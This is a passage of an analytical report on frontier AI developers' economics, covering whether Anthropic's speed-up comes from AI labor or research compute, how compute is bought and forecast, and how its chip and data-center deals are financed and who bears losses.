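Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that labor caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts the share of the acceleration due to AI below one half. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the question, because a company can greatly increase its experiments without its largest training runs growing any faster.

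Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. For methods to improve three times as fast with no extra research compute, labor has to rise 7.4-fold. If research compute doubles as well, labor has to rise only 4.2-fold. When more of the acceleration comes from compute, rivals can buy more of it, which would make a lead over rivals with money less permanent and a lead over everyone else more permanent.

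### Leaks, copies and rivals that automate too

In Gan's model of competing developers, no developer can get ahead if they all publish their research findings immediately. Real developers publish late or not at all, but their ideas still spread through papers, departing employees and models that others can copy.

Leaks limit how many months a follower can lag, but each month of lag represents more progress when research is fast. If every important method reaches rivals within six months, the leader is never more than six months ahead on methods. If research moves twice as fast, those six months contain a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Leaks would have to speed up along with research to keep the gap in methods the same size.

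Rivals could catch up more slowly if the leader uses its best model only for internal research, because they would have no outputs to copy. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the information could help other developers move faster.

Rivals can automate their own research instead of waiting for leaks. In 2026 OpenAI sponsored a conference on the subject that attracted researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information. Investors put $650 million into one startup pursuing self-improving AI, Recursive Superintelligence, and $50 million into another, Inherent. If rivals get equally useful AI researchers a few months after the leader, they go through the same acceleration with the same delay. If m is above zero, the capability gap would still widen for a time, but a rival with more compute could overtake the leader.

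Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast once AI fully automates the research, even if it does not keep accelerating. A leader that reached this stage six months before its rivals would gain an extra six to twelve months of progress at the old pace. It would keep that head start, which would stop growing once the others had automated too. Cotra gives more weight to the possibility that the acceleration compounds, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A follower a few months behind might then have very little time to respond.

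### How to recognize a lasting lead

Benchmark scores and the length of tasks models can complete cannot settle the question, because the two measures can show opposite trends for the same two developers, and developers keep some of their best models private. Better evidence would come from tracking how much compute a rival needs to match the leader, and what happens when the rival gets more compute or better information.

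| What to measure | Sign of a lasting lead | Sign of a temporary lead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a rival needs to match the leader's best model of the day | Rises year after year | Holds steady or falls |
| Leader's pace when its research compute grows no faster than before | Keeps increasing | Jumps once, then levels off |
| Results of a rival with more research compute | Still falls further behind | Catches up within a few releases |
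| Effect of learning the leader's methods | Small, because the leader has already moved on | Closes most of the gap |
| Leader's best model, including unreleased ones | Stays ahead for several generations | Loses first place from time to time |

Anthropic's pace has increased, but METR could not tell with any precision how much of the increase came from AI and how much from research compute. The other rows require comparable data from at least two developers, including data on their unreleased models.

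Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The company has released its first figures. Those on automation and compute would help show why a developer was speeding up, and if rivals published theirs too, outsiders could begin to see whether one company was pulling away from the rest. Outside checks would also matter. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

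## How do developers decide how much compute to buy?

Developers use the same stock of chips for research, training and serving customers, and they have to order most of it before they know how much they will need. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. In that time, a fast-growing developer's revenue may rise tenfold or stall, but the developer owes the same amount either way.

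In a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel questioned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at length about how much compute to buy. Amodei's answers are the fullest public account of how a developer makes this decision, and Anthropic's later prospectus contains figures to compare them with.

### Forecasting revenue two years ahead

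Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after roughly tenfold growth in each of the previous two years. Amodei told Patel that two more years of such growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend could order compute costing $1 trillion a year from that date. He put the total at $5 trillion over five years.

If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the $1 trillion annual bill. If the growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would bankrupt the company. The shortfall would then be $200 billion in the first year alone, more than the $141.1 billion that Anthropic has ever raised, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

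Tenfold annual growth is hard to tell apart from fivefold growth while it is happening, because the weekly rates are about 4.5 percent and 3.1 percent. Phillips, in *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*, quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, as saying that "really small movements" in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. Rao spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute decisions.

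The $800 billion case overstates the problem because it assumes that the company commits all its expected revenue to compute. A company that expected $1 trillion in revenue and ordered $500 billion of compute could pay for it with $800 billion in revenue, but not with $250 billion. Amodei made a similar point when he described Anthropic's profit margin as a buffer between buying too much compute and buying too little.

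Patel thought this caution conflicted with Amodei's other predictions. Amodei thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel asked why he wouldn't buy as much compute as possible, since such a system would be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Large companies need legal and security approval before they adopt new software, and new drugs need trials and factories. He thought that trillions in revenue might follow the technology by one or two years, or at most five. A developer that bought compute expecting the revenue sooner could therefore go bankrupt, even if it was right about the technology.

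Long-term contracts with customers would make forecasting easier, but Anthropic has few of them. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers these customers lower prices if they commit to a minimum spend over several years. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in that quarter. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized", according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

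### What happens when the forecast is wrong

Amodei used a simplified model to show how a wrong forecast affects profit. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It expects to use half to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half for research. If the forecast is right, it makes a $50 billion profit. He gave only that case, and the other rows below apply the same ratio of revenue to compute.

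| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion (as forecast) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

With revenue R in billions of dollars:

profit = R − 100

research compute = 100 − R/3

The developer breaks even at $100 billion of revenue. At $300 billion it has no compute left for research.

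In this model, a developer that forecasts demand correctly makes a profit. It makes a larger profit if demand exceeds its forecast, and a loss if demand is more than a third below it. Amodei told Patel that this makes AI different from businesses that lose money for years while they grow, then become profitable and stay that way. A developer that overestimates demand earns less or loses money, but it has more compute left for research and can train a stronger model, so if it survives, part of the lost profit isn't wasted.

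A developer can lose money even when its forecast is right, because training costs can grow rapidly. In another of Amodei's examples, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But if the company spends $10 billion that year training the next model, it loses money overall.

Suppose a developer reserves half its compute for research. By the same ratios, each dollar it spends on compute then supports at most $1.50 of revenue. The table shows how the size of its order affects its annual profit or loss under the three growth paths from the start of this section.

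| Compute ordered per year | Tenfold growth (demand of $1 trillion) | Fivefold growth ($250 billion) | Tenfold growth, a year late ($100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0 | −$750 billion | −$900 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | −$250 billion | −$400 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | −$100 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | 0 |

The largest order breaks even only in the best case. Ordering $500 billion pays well if growth is tenfold but could ruin the company otherwise. Ordering $200 billion earns less profit in that case but risks a much smaller loss. Amodei said Anthropic had settled on supporting "hundreds of billions, not trillions" and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

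### Why developers spend neither all nor none of their compute on research

Amodei stressed that the 50 percent share for research was a round number. The right share depends on how much research compute improves the model, and he assumes that each doubling brings about the same improvement. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion would then help as much as going from $50 billion to $100 billion, at a fiftieth of the cost. If the developer in his example raised the research share from 50 to 70 percent, it would get about half a doubling, but the extra $20 billion could instead have supported $60 billion of revenue.

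The best share also depends on the value of a better model. Let S be research spending in billions of dollars, and let V measure how much the developer gains from improvement, so that research is worth V × ln(S). If customers would use all the remaining compute, the total value is

3 × (100 − S) + V × ln(S)

Another dollar of research costs $3 of revenue and adds V/S, so the total is highest when S = V/3. The best share to spend on research is half if doubling research compute is worth about $104 billion a year (V = 150), and 70 percent if it is worth $146 billion. Patel questioned the value of a doubling, arguing that even diminishing returns could be large if the compute was producing geniuses.

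A developer that spent everything on research would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for next year's compute, Amodei said. If it spent nothing on research, its customers would soon leave for better models.

Actual budgets are close to Amodei's round number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, while Anthropic used about 60 percent of its compute for research.

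### "If your competitor is buying a trillion"

These calculations all leave out competitors. If demand reached $1 trillion, a developer with $200 billion of compute would turn away $700 billion of business, and a competitor with more chips could take it.

Amodei asked whether a developer would gain substantially more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel answered. Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first, and that a forecast off by a single year would destroy any developer.

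The gain could be larger than Amodei suggested. Judging by sales on OpenRouter, a developer with a third of its rival's training compute would sell about a third as much at the same price. But it would also have spent about a third as much, so it would earn roughly as much per dollar spent as its rival and wouldn't necessarily go bankrupt.

Amodei's reply applies best to a rival that depends on investors. Google and Meta can draw on profits from their other businesses, so waiting for them to fail is a poor plan.

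No rival could have bought $1 trillion of compute for 2027. Amodei estimated that the whole industry would build 30 to 40 gigawatts of capacity that year, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, or $300 billion to $600 billion in total. A more realistic threat is a rival that buys two or three times as much compute as Anthropic. That rival could win many of Anthropic's customers with far less risk than in Amodei's example.

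### How Anthropic's forecast turned out

In February, Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat during 2026, and said the company had not bought enough compute for another full year of tenfold growth. At that pace, revenue would have reached an annual rate of about $42 billion by mid-August. Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so demand had grown faster than the trend he had considered too risky to buy compute for.

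The prospectus tracks revenue per dollar of compute. The figures below combine Parekh's summary of the early results, Epoch AI's figure for compute in 2023, and the first-half totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The later quarters come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

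| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.43 billion | $0.09 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

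The second quarter fits Amodei's model well. Demand outran the compute that Anthropic had ordered, and it made an operating profit of $974 million.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on expensive short-term capacity. The premium it paid could explain the whole fall in the ratio. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more than long-term compute, paying long-term prices for the same capacity would have brought the ratio back to about 2.07. Anthropic has not published the actual premium.

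Anthropic ended the quarter with an operating loss of $567 million. A shortage of long-term compute contributed to the loss by leading to expensive late purchases of short-term compute. Amodei's model leaves out such purchases and attributes losses to overestimating demand. According to the filing, as quoted by Rijo, the loss also reflected $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

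Rao has said that a company that buys too much compute goes out of business, and that one that buys too little is no longer at the frontier, which is the "same thing". Underbuying did much less harm to Anthropic in 2026. It paid more for compute and probably lost some sales, but its best model was still one of the top two in November.

Anthropic could make up the shortage only because other companies had spare capacity. Cape Fear Advisors note that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter. That almost equals Anthropic's spending on short-term compute, although neither company's filing connects the two. If they are the same money, Anthropic covered its underestimate with chips that a competitor wasn't using. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that TechCrunch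 instead tied the weaker margins to deals with smaller cloud companies such as Nscale. Either way, spare capacity may not be available in a year when every developer is short of compute.

Anthropic is also trying to delay its largest decisions. Under its Anthropic Direct program, it secures data center capacity early but waits to order chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". It plans to replace short-term compute with this cheaper capacity as it becomes available. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can drop SpaceX's expensive capacity fairly quickly if demand weakens.

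Anthropic's existing orders give a rough idea of the revenue growth it needs. Of about $895 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. If that were its whole compute bill, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue that year to keep its ratio of revenue to compute spending at 1.72. Revenue would have to grow by about 24 percent a quarter, half the rate in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2.4-fold over the year. More short-term purchases would require faster growth, but 2.4-fold is far below the tenfold growth in Amodei's example.

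### Matching rivals or serving customers

A developer that copies its rivals' budgets and one that buys only what its customers need will both spend more when the whole market grows. The difference shows only when a developer spends more than customer demand explains, or holds back while its rivals spend more. Heavy use alone doesn't justify more compute, because customers also have to pay for what they use. According to Rubio-Licht, Elon Musk said the cost of serving Grok Bot, SpaceX's always-on AI agent, was "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

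In 2023 Anthropic spent more than $10 on compute for every dollar of revenue, so customer demand cannot explain its early budgets. It was using investors' money to build models that could compete. By 2026 it was paying extra for short-term compute to keep up with demand, and its prospectus describes buying this capacity "during periods of high demand". Some of the compute may have gone to research, but these purchases are the best evidence that customers now drive a large part of Anthropic's budget.

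Amodei still measures Anthropic against its competitors. He told Patel that Anthropic was buying an amount "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying", though somewhat less than some of them. Epoch AI's estimates roughly support him. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI. If Anthropic's bill in the fourth quarter of 2026 equals the third quarter's, it will have spent about $29 billion over the year, compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending. Epoch AI also finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic could be trying to catch up with OpenAI, or it could be buying what its faster-growing business needs.

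Greg Brockman says that OpenAI buys compute for the demand it expects, and that its plan for 2026 relied on a great deal of growth. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025. To earn $1.72 in revenue per dollar on a $50 billion compute bill, OpenAI would need $86 billion, more than six times its 2025 revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not differ much in revenue per dollar of compute in 2025, although in April 2026 Axios contrasted Anthropic's "spending discipline" with OpenAI's aggressive buying. OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025 and earned roughly 78 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, while Anthropic earned about 68 cents. Anthropic's ratio improved in 2026 because demand surged, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from discipline.

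Meta has the weakest case that customer demand for its AI models requires its budget, because almost all of its revenue comes from advertising. It planned to spend $72 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. In early 2026, it forecast total capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for the year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

On an earnings call in late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it was right for Meta to "aggressively front-load building capacity" in case superintelligence came soon, according to Gizmodo's *Zuck Acknowledges Meta Might Not Use AI Investments for New AI*. If it took longer, he said, Meta would use the extra compute in its core business, and at worst would slow construction until it needed all the capacity it had built. This reasoning depends on when superintelligence might arrive, and would apply even if no rival were spending anything.

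Zuckerberg's other measure, compute per researcher, does depend on rivals, because he uses it to recruit people who could work for them instead. For example, a lab with 1 million chips and 1,000 researchers offers 1,000 chips per researcher, while a lab with 1.7 million chips and 2,000 researchers offers 850. A lab can therefore lead on this measure without having the most compute, as long as it keeps its research staff small. But if its rivals buy more chips, it has to buy more too or employ fewer researchers to keep its lead.

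Google and Amazon have more obvious customers for their data centers because they rent out computing power. In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects that year, and Alphabet up to $185 billion. According to Phillips, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy later told investors that the company had "over $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium", its own AI chip.

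The big cloud companies' spending has also followed a steady path. Epoch AI predicted that their combined capital expenditure would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and they spent $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). They evidently did not make large, sudden changes that quarter in response to one another's announcements. But spending would be just as steady if it followed construction plans made years earlier, and rivalry could have shaped those plans.

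These totals are a poor measure of what frontier developers are spending. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute. But frontier developers are among the cloud companies' largest customers. Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. If OpenAI and Anthropic order more compute to keep up with each other, Microsoft and Amazon can truthfully tell their investors that they are building to meet customer demand.

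## Who pays for the compute, and who loses if demand falls short?

Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease compute worth about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It can sign such contracts because others put up much of the money. Shareholders supply cash, lenders pay for chips and buildings, and suppliers promise to cover some of the losses if a developer stops paying. If demand falls short, the contracts largely determine who loses first.

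### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of funding is equity, the money a company raises by selling shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had raised about $93.5 billion before fees in its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Shareholders have no right to repayment, so the company can lose their money without defaulting.

Leasing lets an AI developer spread payments over many years for chips or buildings that someone else has bought. In a July 2026 filing cited by Cape Fear Advisors, the data center developer TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky.

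The owner of the chips usually borrows to buy them, then leases them to the developer. The lenders rely on the developer's lease payments and take the chips as collateral, which they can sell if the payments stop. They charge more interest when they doubt that a young company will keep paying, so a richer supplier that profits from the deal may guarantee part of the loan.

### How Anthropic got $34.5 billion of chips

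In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, at a time when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies about $49.7 billion of debt behind the plan, with $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for data centers.

The chip deal works like this:

1. Investors agree to lend $34.5 billion to a new company, AI XPV Platform. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the group, which includes Blackstone and several global banks.
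2. AI XPV uses the money to buy racks of TPUs that will draw more than a gigawatt of power.
3. Anthropic leases the racks from AI XPV for five years.
4. AI XPV uses the lease payments to pay interest and repay the loans.

AI XPV is a special-purpose company that exists only for this deal. Its lenders have a claim on one set of racks and one stream of payments, and they don't have to worry about another business's debts. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the loan never gets far ahead of the equipment they could sell.

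The debt has three parts, or tranches, with different claims on the money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, supports the first $30 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom covers any shortfall they have, up to a reported $29 billion. The B investors get any sale proceeds left over.

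The table below shows who would lose what if Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding. It ignores interest, and in practice Anthropic will have repaid some of the debt before the last racks arrive.

| Racks sell for | Loss to B investors | Cost to Broadcom | Loss to A1 and A2 investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $12 billion | $4.5 billion | $18 billion | 0 |
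| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

A2 investors accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than B investors, which saves about $660 million a year on $24 billion. But A2 investors are also repaid first, and would have accepted a somewhat lower rate for that reason alone. Broadcom's support is therefore worth at most about $660 million a year on this tranche.

The racks may not sell for much if Anthropic defaults. If each year's hardware does 1.4 times as much work per dollar as the previous year's, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a two-year-old rack is worth about half its original price even in a healthy market. Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak and other companies were also selling chips. Broadcom would then have to pay while its own sales were probably falling.

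### Data centers with a second guarantor

Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings for the racks, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They will lease this capacity to the cloud company Fluidstack, which will rent it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the risk passes from one company to another. TeraWulf has committed to pay for completing the buildings, so it bears much of the risk of delays and overspending. Fluidstack starts paying rent when TeraWulf delivers each building, under an initial ten-year lease, and Google's guarantee begins at the same time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the unpaid rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for the guarantee, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

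The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent interest, which suggests lenders see substantial risk even with Google's support. Epoch AI points to possible construction delays and the limits on the guarantee.

### How much Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $517 billion to $901 billion. They differ in date and in what they count.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
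|---|---|---|
| September 9 | $517 billion | Deals known before Anthropic published its prospectus |
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud contracts, plus leases on chips |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases with fixed amounts, including leases that had not started and deals signed after September |
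| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated |

The September figure is from Parekh. Both October figures come from the original prospectus. Forlini reports the lower one and lists $125.2 billion of leases for Anthropic's own data centers separately, while Kahn reports the higher one, which includes chip leases. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the same document. Most of the jump to $895.4 billion a week later therefore came from wider counting rather than new contracts.

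The November total excludes deals with no fixed dollar amount, under which Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including these deals brings the total to more than $1 trillion. Forlini's range probably includes an earlier estimate of the same deals.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If payments are even within each later period, Anthropic will owe about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year from then until 2045.

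OpenAI has no public filing, so its total is less certain. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists signed contracts worth $730.4 billion for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. On the same basis, it counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic.

OpenAI plans to spend more on compute than it has contracted for, and it can cut the uncontracted spending much more easily. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company raised its planned compute spending from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. In its July presentation to investors, OpenAI also projected that it would burn through $278 billion of cash.

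### Who can walk away

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments in Anthropic's November 2 filing comes from deals that one side can end or that depend on some condition. The other $681.6 billion has no such exit. Cape Fear Advisors point out that only $4.3 billion of the cancellable or conditional amount falls due by September 2027, so about 94 percent of the first year's bill is fixed.

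Of Anthropic's fixed commitments, Google's contract accounts for at least $121.3 billion, Amazon's for $110.0 billion and Microsoft's for $44.9 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that Anthropic owes these minimums even if it leaves the capacity idle, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. If a data center is late, Anthropic therefore pays for it later. Anthropic can also end these three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to AIStockWire.

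Many of the conditions on the remaining $213.8 billion would not help Anthropic if demand fell. For example, $34.9 billion of its deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its facility, but that clause would not release Anthropic if its own customers left. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has more freedom to cancel.

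Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. As of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue. Even if all of it arrived in the year starting in October, it would cover only 15 percent of the compute payments due that year.

### How long Anthropic could last

Anthropic now has a cushion of roughly $250 billion. It already had $131 billion, its public offering added $93.5 billion, and suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale at the same time.

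Suppose Anthropic cancels nothing, raises no more money, pays its compute bills on the even schedule above and keeps its other cash costs at the third-quarter rate of about $23 billion a year. Its cash would then last until about late 2030 if revenue stays at $68 billion a year, or until about mid-2029 if revenue falls by half and stays there.

These rough estimates suggest that a disappointing year would not make Anthropic default. Shareholders would lose first, because the share price would fall as soon as investors expected slower growth, perhaps years before any lender went unpaid. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's loans to Anthropic convert into 1.84 billion shares, so a fall of $10 a share would reduce the value of Amazon's planned holding alone by $18.4 billion.

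OpenAI probably has less protection. It expects to use up far more cash than Anthropic has been using, and much of its plan depends on money it has not yet raised. In October it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion to fund itself until a stock-market listing in 2027.

### Why owners can lose less than renters

Pichai and Zuckerberg have said that their companies can put spare capacity to other uses. Suppose a renter and an owner each have compute that costs $20 billion a year, and demand for their AI models uses only half of it. The renter pays $10 billion for idle chips. If the owner can earn $6 billion by moving its idle chips to advertising or cloud computing, it loses only $4 billion. Its other profits can cover that loss, whereas the renter has to ask investors for more money.

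A renter can try to sublet, much as SpaceX has rented out capacity it owns, but other developers would also have chips to spare. Owners face the same problem on a larger scale. If AI demand fell everywhere, Google might have more compute than its own products needed just as its cloud customers cut back. It might also have to cover Fluidstack's rent, and its stake in Anthropic would lose value. Meta is less exposed to other developers, but it also rents some of its compute, and AIStockWire lists $65.2 billion of its signed contracts.

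Lenders already treat the big companies differently. Oracle's credit rating fell in July 2026, while Microsoft's and Meta's did not change, even though both had larger lease obligations. Bawa (2026) compares the three companies in *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*. Microsoft depends on OpenAI for about as much future business as Oracle does, but can more easily absorb the loss of a customer.

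Smaller suppliers could fare much worse. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares AI developers' commitments with the annual revenue of the companies that must deliver the capacity, and puts the ratio at 9.9 for Oracle and 3,133 for Nscale, which has hardly begun to earn money. A company like Nscale would have almost no revenue if its main customer left.

### When suppliers invest in their customers

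Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which then buys $10 billion of chips from it. The chipmaker reports higher sales and may cite them as evidence of strong demand, even though it has in effect funded the purchase itself and no outside customer has paid for any AI. If enough suppliers do this, demand looks stronger than it is, and they may build too much.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Seven of them bought the $26.0 billion of shares in the private sale. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute also lend it money. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon therefore profits from Anthropic's rising value as well as from its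 orders.

Broadcom's agreement comes closest to the simple example. Besides providing a guarantee, Broadcom leases equipment directly to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are written promises to pay later, in place of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. At 9 percent, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

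Some suppliers also reward larger orders with the right to buy their shares. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, gave Anthropic the right to buy its shares at a fixed price of $111.33. *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that after an initial $11.6 billion of orders, each further $1 billion earns Anthropic the right to buy about 516,000 more shares. Even if Akamai's shares rose to twice that price, the right would be worth only about $57 million, or 6 percent of the extra order. That is probably too little to make Anthropic buy compute it doesn't need.

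Outside customers now pay for a great deal of compute, which is the best reply to the worry about circular money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.7 times its compute bill. Suppliers put $26.0 billion into its shares, less than a tenth of the minimum it owes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The B investors in the chip deal, who had no chips to sell, lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support.

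This reply is strong for the compute Anthropic uses today. It is weaker for the $117 billion a year that Anthropic will owe from late 2027, because customers have not promised to buy what that capacity will produce. It was also weaker for OpenAI in 2025, when revenue covered only about three quarters of the company's compute bill and investors had to cover the rest. Microsoft and SoftBank, both OpenAI investors, supplied about 9 percent of that revenue, which is too little to suggest that OpenAI's customers were mostly its own backers.

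Supplier finance may also disappear when a developer needs it most. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which the published contract does not disclose. If Anthropic missed those targets, it could lose some of this money while it was also losing customers.

### The Bank of England's warning

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that heavy borrowing for AI was making the world's financial system riskier. In its Financial Stability Report, the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (quoted in Reuters, 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). It worries that such financing helps trouble in one area spread to others. Reuters also reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Losses could therefore reach investors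 who had never bought shares in an AI developer. The Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" by some measures after their recent falls, and depended on AI producing the profits investors expect (Reuters, 2026).

Something like this happened on a small scale on October 8, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating among investors. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day, Oracle's 6 percent and Broadcom's 5 percent. Most of the gap between the two revenue figures arose because investors had adjusted OpenAI's upward to include sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic's figure also includes. The falls fit the Bank's worry about how trouble spreads, though the timing does not prove that the report caused them.

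### Does finance limit the race?

Epoch AI argues that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit frontier developers' compute in the near term. Investors assembled much of the nearly $50 billion behind Anthropic's plan before the company's revenue took off in 2026. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2028. Anthropic also sold its shares above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Oracle says it has the money to serve OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

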